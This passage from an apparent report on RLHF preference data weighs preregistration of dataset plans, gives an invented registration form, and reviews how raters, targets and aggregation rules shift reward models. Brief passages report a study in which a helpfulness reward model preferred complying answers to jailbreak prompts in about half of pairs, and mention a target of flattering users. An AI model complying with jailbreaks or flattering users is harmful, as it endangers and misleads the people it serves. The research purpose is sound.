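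Publishing the code, the usual remedy in machine learning, addresses a different problem. As Vaccaro points out, it lets others rerun the pipeline that the researchers reported. In the example above, anyone who reran the winning pipeline on the same data would get the same 3.7 points but learn nothing about the other nineteen pipelines.

None of the 115 biostatistics articles that Lange and colleagues surveyed described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses, although many reported that results were "as expected". In 106 of the articles, the evaluation included a method proposed in the same article. Lange and colleagues warn that researchers who invent a method often try it out on the same data they later use to evaluate it, and may be biased without realising it. A developer who releases a preference dataset together with a reward model trained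 on it is in much the same position. Papers often omit even the final design choices. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers made their annotation guidelines available for only 34.1 per cent of tasks and described the annotators' training for 18.7 per cent.

A second team could detect selection by collecting fresh ratings and finding that the gain disappears, so the claim that readers cannot detect it is too strong if taken literally. But human comparisons are expensive, and few teams will pay for them to check someone else's dataset.

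### The forms that van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued that researchers could preregister almost every kind of NLP paper, apart from position papers, and they drafted forms for each. One difficulty is that the data often exist already, because everyone tests on the same public datasets. They answer that a plan is still worth registering if the models' output and people's judgments of that output do not exist yet. By the same reasoning, a developer could register a test of a new reward model on an old preference dataset, as long as nobody had seen how the model scored.

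Van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that it is "at least a bit unexpected" to preregister the collection of a dataset, which need not test any hypothesis, but they reply that no study is free of expectations. Their form for dataset papers has ten questions, which cover the goal and intended application, the sampling strategy, how much data to collect and when to stop, the annotators' background, and the properties the data should have. None of the questions concerns aggregation. A separate form for human evaluations, which draws on a datasheet by Shimorina and Belz, covers the evaluators' training, what they see on the screen and how the researchers process their responses. Anyone building a preference dataset would need both forms. They would also want to answer what would count as an unsuccessful result, a question that appears only in the form for repeating earlier experiments. Van Miltenburg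 and colleagues call the forms preliminary and say that in their experience preregistration adds little work, since an ethics application or a datasheet requires much of the same information.

*Resource papers as registered reports* (van Miltenburg, 2023) proposes that one language technology journal accept dataset papers in that format. Reviewers could then object to a poor design or the treatment of workers while the builders could still change the plan. Builders would submit the plan after a small pilot, because annotation guidelines usually need a few rounds of revision.

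The psychologist Daniël Lakens holds that the core value of preregistration is to let others judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false prediction. Van Miltenburg accepts this but says that it often does not apply in NLP, and relies mostly on side benefits such as early feedback. This is a large concession, because the five premises are all about whether readers can trust a result, and they support preregistration only when a developer claims something that could turn out to be false.

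### Which claims a registration protects

Registration is useful when a developer makes a claim that could fail, such as "This reward model represents the preferences of British adults" or "method A beats method B on these data". A developer who says only that a file contains 40,000 comparisons doesn't need it. Both of the quoted claims are vague enough that the developer could reinterpret them after seeing the results. Lange and colleagues want researchers to define "performs better" and specify the setting in advance. For the claim about British adults, the developer would have to state which adults, which prompts, and how close the predictions must come. (In medicine, an exact statement of the quantity that a trial estimates is called an estimand.) Once these details are on file, readers can check whether the developer has changed the group, the measure or the pipeline.

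Registering a plan does not show that its target is good. A company could register a bad target, such as predicting which answers users find most flattering, follow its plan perfectly, and prove that its reward model meets that target. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, says that registering "offers no guarantees of greater construct validity", the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. The post recommends registration for the more modest purpose of keeping researchers aware that their goal may be drifting.

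A registry can also preserve some record of failures. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, proposes linking a registry to a journal that accepts negative results, so that researchers do not publish only the methods that worked. If a builder makes the plan for a preference dataset public and later abandons the dataset, at least the plan remains on record.

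Two recent studies show how researchers can protect a claim by registering their plans. *TypedCSIP* (2026), on classifying conflicts between Chinese laws, fixed its decision rule and the number of runs at 18, and ruled out adding more. The researchers also tied the random seeds, which determine each run's chance elements, to a digital fingerprint of the registered file, so that nobody could search for seeds that gave favourable results. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) is closer to preference data because language models do the rating. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed their code before comparing any model output with the criterion. After exploring one set of data, they generated ratings for a second set with the same code and analysed them once. They list their deviations from the plan, including some regenerated outputs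 and a scoring defect.

### A registration for an invented dataset

No single form described so far fits preference data very well, so the example below combines the forms from van Miltenburg and colleagues with Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents. Related kinds of work also have templates, such as PREP-Eval by Paskov, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo for evaluations of AI systems.

In the example, a developer wants to know which answers British adults prefer when they are worried and ask a chatbot for help, like the panicking speaker who got one warm answer and one blunt one. The developer can afford 40,000 human comparisons.

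| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | For each pair of answers to a worried user, the share of adults in Great Britain who would rather receive answer A. Accuracy and benefit to the user are not part of the target. |
| Claim | A reward model trained on these ratings predicts those shares. |
| Existing data and pilot | No ratings exist yet. Thirty staff tried three wordings of the question, and the team kept the one that fewest people misread. The team trained no reward model on the pilot answers. |
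| Population | Adults aged 18 or over who live in Great Britain and read English. |
| Recruitment | 1,000 people from one named survey panel, with census-based quotas for age, sex, region and education. 500 people rate training pairs and the other 500 rate test pairs. |
| Exclusion | Replace anyone who fails both attention checks or finishes in under six minutes. Never remove a rater for disagreeing with others. Each rater sees two pairs twice. Inconsistent raters stay in, and the paper also gives the result without them. |
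| Exact question | "Imagine you had sent this message. Which answer would you rather receive?" Options: A, B, no preference. Random order on the screen. Screenshots and the practice example attached. |
| Raters per item | 2,000 training pairs with 10 raters each, and 200 test pairs with 100 raters each. Every rater judges 40 different pairs. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when every pair has its full number of valid ratings, or on 30 June if that comes first. Drop any pair with less than 80 per cent of its ratings. Nobody tests the reward model before collection ends. |
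| Aggregation and ties | The label is the share of raters who chose A. "No preference" counts as half a vote for each answer. Even splits stay in the data as 0.5. |
| Judge model | A language model rates 10,000 extra pairs. These ratings go in a separate file and play no part in the main test. Exact version, access date, settings and full prompt attached. The model judges each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counts as a tie. One retry after a refusal, then a blank. |
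| Failure | On the test pairs, the average gap between predicted and observed shares is above 10 points, or above 15 points in any of three age groups, or no smaller than the gap from guessing 50 per cent every time. |
| Changes between rounds | Four weekly rounds of 500 training pairs, with answers from the current model. A dated entry before each round lists every change, the reason, and who had seen which results. If over 40 per cent of first-round answers are "no preference", later rounds use pairs that differ more in tone. Ratings under different wordings stay in separate files. |

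The form includes the exact question and the screenshots because small details of presentation can change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which changes to the interface and people's training shifted the preferences they expressed, although the underlying reward stayed the same. A plan that said only "raters will choose the better answer" would leave the developer free to try several versions of the task.

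The limits under "failure" depend on the number of raters. When opinion on a test pair is almost evenly divided, the share observed among 100 raters has a standard error of about 5 points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Even perfect predictions would miss the observed share by about 4 points on average, and by about 7 points within an age group of 33 people, so limits of 10 and 15 points leave some room for real error. With only 10 raters per pair, perfect predictions would miss by nearly 13 points on average and fail. The comparison with a constant guess of 50 per cent is needed because, if most pairs split people almost evenly, a reward model that had learned nothing could stay within 10 points.

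For the judge model, Vaccaro recommends recording the full version name, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and keeping complete logs, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. The checklist in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds a rule for combining verdicts across prompts, which the developer would need if it planned to use more than one prompt.

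Changes between rounds are the hardest part to plan. Because the answers should come from the model in training, most of them do not exist when the developer registers, but the developer can still register how it will select them. Vaccaro's template also allows staged designs, in which researchers state in advance how they will respond to a pilot's results, as with the 40 per cent rule above. For unforeseen changes, van Miltenburg suggests explaining small ones in the final report and sending larger ones to the journal's editor. A developer with no editor has only the log, so the log must record who had seen which results before each change. Rewording a confusing instruction after reading raters' complaints does little harm to the claim. But if the team rewords the question because an early reward model did badly among older raters, its claim about that age group becomes exploratory and needs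 fresh ratings to confirm it.

Suppose the average gap turns out to be 17 points, and the reward model happens to match the company's own policy on tone quite well. Registration would not prevent the developer from releasing the ratings as a policy dataset. But anyone who looks up the form will see that the target was the preferences of British adults, that the limit was 10 points, and that the raters were asked which answer they would like to receive, with no mention of a policy.

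## The case against preregistration

Most critics of preregistration accept that a developer can mislead readers by trying twenty pipelines and reporting one, but they doubt that a dated plan is the right remedy. Some think it would do harm. Much of their argument comes from psychology and epidemiology, and some parts apply to preference data better than others.

### Datasets as tools

A preference dataset is a tool, like a telescope, and isn't true or false, so a developer that makes no claim about it has nothing to preregister.

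Some developers also have a reason to leave the criteria open. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols deliberately give raters little guidance on how to judge an answer. When the raters are experts, the people collecting the data often feel it is not their place to list the factors that matter, so they leave the reward model to learn them from the experts' choices. A developer running such a project is trying to find out what experts value, and registering the criteria beforehand would assume the answer.

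Søgaard and colleagues make a similar point about research on how models behave, in a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who does not. Socart's example is a 2019 study by Pires and colleagues, which found that a language model trained on many languages could carry knowledge from one language to another, even across scripts, and did so best between languages of similar structure. Socart asks how the researchers could have foreseen these findings, or even which comparisons would be interesting. Zeny answers that they could have defined the search in advance, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing.

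Zeny's second answer is the better one, and accepting it means accepting the objection for any dataset released without a claim. But a developer that says its reward model has learned what experts value has made a claim, and it chose who counted as an expert. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* also warns that experts can judge citations lazily, so the model may have learned a bad habit. Reuse is a harder problem, because Anthropic could not have registered a plan for everything that others might do with the helpfulness comparisons it released. Anyone who later makes a claim about such data would have to register it, but by then they may have already seen the public ratings.

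### Guidelines that improve with use

Researchers collect preference data in rounds and usually improve the instructions for raters between rounds. Critics worry that a preregistered plan would preserve early mistakes.

The best evidence for this comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers grade the output of a language model that picked out named entities in tweets. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another had not considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading, and more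 time might not solve this because new outputs keep raising new cases. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which a rigid plan would require every rater to do.

*LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that revising annotation guidelines while building a dataset can improve agreement between annotators. Two doctoral students used a conference's existing guidelines to decide which kind of lazy criticism, if any, each of 50 passages from peer reviews contained. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (read like the Fleiss' kappa in the hate speech experiment), was 0.31. The researchers added categories and fuller descriptions, and kappa rose to 0.38 on the same passages. After they also added worked examples, kappa reached 0.52 on 50 new passages.

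The same project also suggests the best reply, which is to revise the guidelines first and register afterwards. Once the guidelines were final, Purkayastha and colleagues recruited new annotators who had not helped write them. Agreement among these annotators was 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48 in the three rounds. Each round had only 50 passages, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.36 could be chance, and practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the researchers could have registered a plan just before the new annotators started without losing anything.

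Larger projects also have gaps between rounds of data collection. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, gathered opinions from 3,603 annotators in five countries in two waves, the first in April and May 2025 and the second starting in September. A developer on that schedule has months to revise its instructions and file a second plan.

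A developer that receives ratings every week has no such gap, and some builders never intend to stop revising. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes guidelines that people who stutter helped write for labeling stuttered speech. The builders promise to keep revising them as that community advises, and they publish a table of the changes so far, with the session that prompted each one. According to the interviews in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), engineers who label data for self-driving cars also refine their rules as rare cases turn up, even though mistakes can kill people. For work like this, a dated log of changes is more realistic than a fixed plan.

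The critics also face the difficulty that the developers who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or may have lowered the standard to fit the model's output. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and lay users, and raises the question of how far they were refining their criteria and how far they were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. Shankar and colleagues themselves say that their participants' criteria adapted to the model's behaviour. If a developer's instructions drift toward whatever its current model does well, the reward model will overrate that model. With a log of the changes, readers could at least check whether each one made the task clearer or merely easier to pass.

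### Ann, Bob and the registry

Socart does not think all HARKing is bad, and he gives an example. Two researchers, Ann and Bob, suspect that R2 is better than R0, R1 and R3, three other techniques for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ann tests them on three datasets and finds that R1 is better than R2. She publishes this because it is new, vaguely implying that she had expected it. Bob gets the same results on the same datasets, but he tries others until he has three on which R2 does best, and he publishes those.

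Ann is HARKing and Bob is fishing. Socart argues that Ann serves science better, and that a researcher who is free to change the hypothesis is less tempted to search for favorable data. If a registry held Ann to R2, she might behave more like Bob.

Zeny replies that a registry should let Ann reclassify her work as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues agree. This keeps what is good about Ann's conduct and removes the pretence that she predicted R1, which matters more than Socart allows. If the four techniques were equally good, one other than R2 would come out on top three times in four. Readers will allow for this, and want to see R1 win again, only if they know that Ann picked it after seeing the results.

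Socart also argues that registration would favour predictable work. If it became a mark of prestige, supervisors would steer students toward safe hypotheses. If reviewers kept preferring positive results, researchers would register only what they were sure would succeed, and publication bias could get worse. He adds that negative results are harder to establish in this field, because one good result shows that a technique can help with some task, but showing that it never helps would require trying every version on every dataset. Zeny accepts this and claims only that reviewers who judge a plan before the results exist cannot hold a negative result against it. There is a stronger reply for preference data, where a claim can be narrow enough to test decisively. If a reward model were claimed to predict the preferences of British adults to within 10 points on a stated set of prompts, a failure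 to do so would be clear and informative.

Socart suspects that a registry would only make flag-planting, the rush to publish first, start earlier. In his example, Bob registers an idea before doing any work, Ann gives up on it, and Bob never finishes. If anyone may pursue a registered idea, a richer laboratory can read Bob's plan and beat him to the result. Keeping plans private until publication would solve this, though two teams might then duplicate each other's work. Commercial developers would want privacy anyway to protect trade secrets.

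A more serious objection is that people can game a registry. Socart imagines that Hippocrates, the Greek physician, has to register a study of ten soldiers with brain injuries. He has two ideas, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. He examines the soldiers and notices that many have turned cold-hearted but few complain of heartache, while nearly all the deluded or forgetful ones have taken blows to the head. He then registers only the idea about the brain. Collins, in *the preregistration halo*, cites a count in which only half the trials in one economics registry were registered before the intervention began, though late registration does not prove that anyone had seen results.

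Zeny would have researchers register before they collect data. Socart agrees that this would work but objects that few papers in the field collect any. Preregistration suits human preference data because a developer cannot see ratings that nobody has given yet. When a language model acts as judge, however, the developer can run every prompt and setting in private, register the best combination, and run it again the next day. A date stamp on such a plan proves very little unless the developer tests the result against human ratings collected after that date.

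Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory work in areas where a mistake could do real harm, such as legal or medical systems, because checks that prevent false findings also prevent some true ones. They think most research in the field is less dangerous, partly because it is open and others quickly correct mistakes. That reasoning was sound for public benchmarks in 2023, but it applies poorly to the preference data behind a widely used chatbot, which outsiders usually cannot see or correct. By their own test, claims about such data are among those that most need registering.

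The burden on researchers seems tolerable. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, respondents complained mainly about stress and longer projects. Most who had preregistered thought the benefits outweighed these drawbacks, but most who had not tried it did not. People who dislike preregistration may stop using it, so the first group's opinion is probably somewhat too favorable.

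### Openness without a date

In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020) argues that readers need contemporary transparency, which means clear reasons for the present methods, public data, materials and code, and checks on whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. He denies that they need historical transparency, which is knowledge of what the researcher originally planned. If a researcher planned Test A but used Test B, readers should ask whether B was a good choice, and they can do so without knowing about A.

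Rubin applies the same reasoning to hypotheses. Suppose a researcher finds that people who eat apples are in a better mood, then explains this using the known facts that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain it. The explanation does not depend on the new result, so readers can judge how plausible it is and then see how much the result adds, even if they wrongly believe the explanation came first. Rubin admits that a clever researcher can explain almost anything this way, but he expects the explanations to be visibly poor.

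Rubin illustrates selective reporting with a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 20 independent tests of beans that have no effect would produce at least one false positive 64 per cent of the time. The test of green beans gives a p-value of 0.023. Anyone claiming that jelly beans in general are linked to acne should use a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which the green result does not meet. Rubin argues that readers can see all 20 colours in the public data. A researcher who deleted the other 19 would be committing fraud, and a fraudster could also evade preregistration by collecting the data first and registering afterwards.

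This is a strong argument, and open reporting is better than registration for part of the problem. The developer with twenty pipelines whose true gain is zero could publish its ratings and code and report all twenty measured gains. Readers would then see the gains scattered around zero and learn more than they would from one registered result.

But readers can only check what the developer releases. If the developer recruited two rater pools and published one, or rewrote the question after a disappointing batch and left that batch out, nobody could reconstruct the missing pipelines. Rubin would call this fraud if it was done to deceive. In preference data it can be routine, since buyers expect to discard much of the early work as calibration, and an honest team may not think of the discarded batches as results. A plan registered beforehand would show that the second pool existed. Rubin concedes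 that registration may be informative when researchers aren't open enough, and hardly anyone has been that open about human preference data.

His later objection is harder to answer. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2025) argues that a plan loses its value once researchers may depart from it. Rubin's summary of the argument (2024) considers well-meant changes, such as switching to a more suitable test when the data violate an assumption. Because the sample prompted the change, another sample might have led to a different test, and the chance of a false positive rises by an unknown amount. The objection applies strongly to a developer that adjusts its instructions every week. The best defence is the kind of log described earlier, which records the reason for each change and who had seen which results.

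Deborah Mayo, the philosopher whose idea of severity Rubin is discussing, has a more useful test of when selection matters. She asks whether the method would still have exposed a false claim. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), she defends registration on these grounds but also gives cases where searching through data does no damage. One is a police search of a DNA database. If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, searching a million people has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one, so a match is good evidence even though nobody named the suspect beforehand. The developer with twenty pipelines has much weaker evidence, because the best of twenty useless, independent pipelines would show a gain of 3.7 points nearly half the time.

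### Whether HARKing is harmful in itself

Some philosophers think that critics of HARKing have misunderstood what is wrong with it. Aydin Mohseni, in *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, measures harm by the false discovery rate, the share of statistically significant findings that are false:

false discovery rate = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π]

Here π is the share of true hypotheses among those tested, α is the chance that a false one reaches significance, and 1 − β is the chance that a true one does. Mohseni compares a researcher who picks one hypothesis and then tests it with another who tests every hypothesis and reports one of the significant results at random. If their hypotheses are equally likely to be true, π is the same for both, and so is the share of their published findings that are false. A researcher who instead reports the result with the lowest p-value is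 less likely to publish a false finding than one who predicts, because true hypotheses tend to produce lower p-values.

HARKing does harm when the researcher's judgment is good. Suppose that the significance threshold is 0.05 and statistical power is 0.8. If half the hypotheses an expert would choose beforehand are true, about 6 per cent of the expert's significant findings will be false. If only a tenth of all the available hypotheses are true, 36 per cent of the significant findings from trawling through them will be false. Readers who mistake one of these findings for a prediction will trust it far too much. When experts guess worse than chance, as political pundits sometimes do, trawling is more reliable. If only one in twenty of the experts' predictions is true, 54 per cent of their significant findings will be false.

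Mohseni also describes a mixed strategy, in which researchers test their best idea first and trawl the data only if it fails. Under this strategy, a stricter significance threshold can increase the false discovery rate, because more good ideas fail the test and more researchers turn to poor ones. The same could happen if a conference set a high pass mark for reward models but let developers choose the target afterwards.

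Mohseni says that he is not defending HARKing, and suggests doing it openly when missing a true finding would be worse than reporting a false one, as in an early search for cancer treatments. His measure also leaves out two things that matter for reward models. It gives the share of published findings that are false but not the number, and a researcher who trawls publishes more true findings and more false ones. It also treats each hypothesis as true or false, whereas a developer usually reports the size of a gain. Choosing the largest of several measured gains exaggerates its size even when the gain is real.

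The condition about judgment matters most when a developer switches a dataset's purpose from measuring public opinion to representing company policy. People who design a dataset for policy choose raters and wording for that purpose, so their claim has a fair chance of being true before any testing. The same claim is much less likely to be true of ratings from a cross-section of the public, but a reader who doesn't know about the switch will assume the developer designed the dataset for policy.

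### Registering a weak theory

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject both the strong claim that registration solves statistical problems and the weaker claim that it nudges researchers to think harder. They argue that a test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that in psychology the match is usually poor. If someone correctly guessed the outcome of an experiment at random, nobody would rely on that "theory" for the next prediction, and registering the guess would not improve it. They also see nothing wrong with an explanation devised after the experiment, so long as researchers test it as rigorously as any other.

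An earlier version of the paper was titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who had written papers with four of its seven authors, answered it sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He lists ten points of agreement, including that registration does not make up for weak theory and that people should not glorify it. He disagrees about its purpose, which he says is to stop researchers from using the same data to find a hypothesis and then test it, something people do without noticing. A theory strong enough to dictate a single analysis would remove the temptation, but he doubts psychology has one, and he points out that even astrophysicists hide parts of their data from themselves while choosing their methods.

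Wagenmakers has the stronger argument about bias, and the theory connecting ratings to values is not strong enough to dictate one pipeline. Developers could copy the astrophysicists by settling their exclusion rules on ratings in which a colleague had secretly shuffled the A and B labels. But neither preregistration nor blinding solves the problem that Szollosi and colleagues raise, since a developer can register a bad target. To claim that the answers worried people prefer also help them, a developer would need an argument that people choose what is good for them, which registration cannot provide.

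### Binding plans, rigid plans and declared purposes

Only some of these objections are reasons not to hold a developer to a dated plan at all. A plan is of no use to a developer that makes no claim, and of little use to one that publishes every rating it collected, including the failures, and reports every reasonable analysis. If a cheap AI judge can reproduce the labels overnight, the plan's date is almost useless by itself. A plan may also take more work than it saves when mistakes would be harmless and easy for others to correct.

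Drifting criteria, hard cases and Ann's surprise are objections only to plans that nobody may change. A plan can allow revisions, but by Rubin's argument about deviations, each change prompted by the results makes it weaker as evidence. A developer cannot be completely free to learn from its ratings and also use them as a strict test of what it believed beforehand. It can learn from the early rounds and keep the last round, with fresh raters, for the test.

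The critics' arguments barely weaken the case for declaring a purpose, and several strengthen it. Rubin wants clear reasons for every choice, Szollosi and colleagues want a better argument connecting measurements to theory, and Søgaard and colleagues would add questions about annotators' demographics to the form for datasets. Deliberately vague criteria are the closest to a problem, because a developer that leaves the standard to its experts cannot state it in advance. The developer can still say that it did so, who the experts were, and why it trusted their judgment.

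## How much the target, raters and aggregation rule change the result

The case for registering a plan rests on different versions of a dataset giving different results. If every sensible rater pool and aggregation rule produced much the same reward model, a developer would gain nothing by choosing among them, and readers wouldn't need to know the choice. Simple arithmetic shows that these choices can change the result, and several recent experiments show which results they affect and by how much.

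### One hundred raters and three answers

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A therefore beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40, and B beats C unanimously. A rule that counts votes pair by pair would put A first.

Now suppose the developer pools all the individual choices, with each pair appearing equally often, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons overall and C wins 20 per cent. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, or 70 per cent overall, so the fitted model ranks B first.

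This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Writing σ for the sigmoid and r for the score, the conditions for A and B are:

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B) − r(C)) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

B has more wins, so it gets the higher score. With A's score set at 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
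|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the winner of the first pair wrong, and collecting more ratings from the same people would not help.

Small changes to the design put A back in first place. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, A wins every comparison. A also comes first if the comparisons leave out C, or if raters see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Raters can also make A win by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 59.5 per cent and A wins.

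There is a case for either winner. Most raters rank A first, but 40 rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. The right choice depends on what the raters are there to do, which is the question behind Coyne's three roles.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. When hidden context varies, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. As with other voting rules, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as the 21 raters did.

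The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real preference data are much sparser, often with only two answers per prompt, so the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to the next. The example with 100 raters therefore shows what can go wrong but doesn't establish how often it happens.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons between answers can always recover the average benefit to users. A developer that declares average benefit as its target but collects only comparisons may therefore be unable to meet it. They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes, but the information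 matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how strongly, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out, even though including it would do more good on average.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the raters' votes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the fitted model scores all three equally and the three majorities are lost. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model able to draw finer distinctions between answers also runs into more of these cycles. The choice of base model is therefore partly a choice about aggregation. The paper also cites a more reassuring result, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, though the "majority" is then one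 person.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study in Malaysia, found a similar mismatch in real ratings. Twenty people judged whether answers to locally contentious questions were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, again called A, B and C. When only the most accepted answer to each prompt counted, A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14. But B had the most acceptances overall, with 220 to A's 212 and C's 193. On 79 per cent of the prompts, picking one winner discarded another answer that at least two of the three people had accepted. With so few raters there must have been many ties, and Chua and colleagues don't say exactly how they broke them, so the aggregation rule may also have given A some of its lead by favouring the answer listed first.

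### The same conversations under different standards

Anthropic asked for helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately, so its comparisons allow a fairly direct test of how the target changes the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied.

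The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the combined model in 25.1 per cent and the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness model scored the answer that raters had found more helpful higher 72.6 per cent of the time, the combined model 68.2 per cent and the harmlessness model 49.5 per cent, which is no better than chance.

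Someone who downloaded the combined file without knowing its history could not explain these large differences. The instructions are only part of the cause. The conversations also differ, because workers collecting the harmlessness data were trying to provoke the model. The test measures which of two prepared answers a reward model prefers, and a chatbot tuned with that reward model might write neither.

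Even within the harmlessness half, the standard the raters applied is unclear. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to find out by checking the raters' choices against written principles. Neither Anthropic's dataset nor PKU-SafeRLHF, the other dataset they studied, came with a full list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from the Collective Constitutional AI project, including "reject cruelty", "be helpful" and "protect free speech". They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which of two answers, if either, fit each principle better.

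The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, so someone had to weigh them against each other. More surprisingly, when the principles favoured the same answer, Anthropic's raters chose the other one in 28.9 per cent of pairs. The figures for PKU-SafeRLHF were 14.4 per cent for overall preference, 14.0 per cent for safety judgements and 20.0 per cent for helpfulness judgements.

Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which is too strong. They count the principles as agreeing if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, so one principle can decide the result even if the other 20 favour neither answer. If that principle is "be helpful", a rater who was asked about harm had good reason to ignore it. The measure also depends largely on GPT-4o's own judgement. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o simply which answer was better, it contradicted the agreed principles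 in under 1 per cent of Anthropic's pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which come from other companies, did so in 9.3 and 15.6 per cent. Both rates are well below the raters' 28.9 per cent, so GPT-4o's quirks probably don't explain all of the raters' disagreement. But the rest could be due to carelessness or to a standard that nobody wrote down. If Anthropic had published its own list of principles, outsiders could at least have measured how often raters broke them.

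### Experts, crowds and inconsistent raters

The clearest comparison of rater pools uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. Counting a tie as a verdict, the two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent.

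Jha found a similar result in MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark covering other tasks and models. The people who built that benchmark and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5 per cent of 246 comparable items. Close calls alone do not explain the disagreement in MultiPref, which was no more common when the two models being compared were close in quality than when they were far apart.

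The 9.2 per cent cannot all be attributed to expertise. MultiPref's two experts disagreed on about half of all items, so a second pair would presumably also have contradicted the first pair sometimes. Jha had only two experts per item and could not measure how often. The cause makes no practical difference to a developer, since hiring other people would have changed the label either way, but it matters to anyone claiming that experts and the public hold different values.

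Removing people from a pool also changes the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters, 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts on harm flipped. One inconsistent rater scored a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, and a rewording of the same request 0. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

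Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may come from the rating scale, since a rater who puts nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. A developer therefore can't screen out inconsistent raters at recruitment and has to decide what to do with them after their ratings arrive, when it may already know which decision helps.

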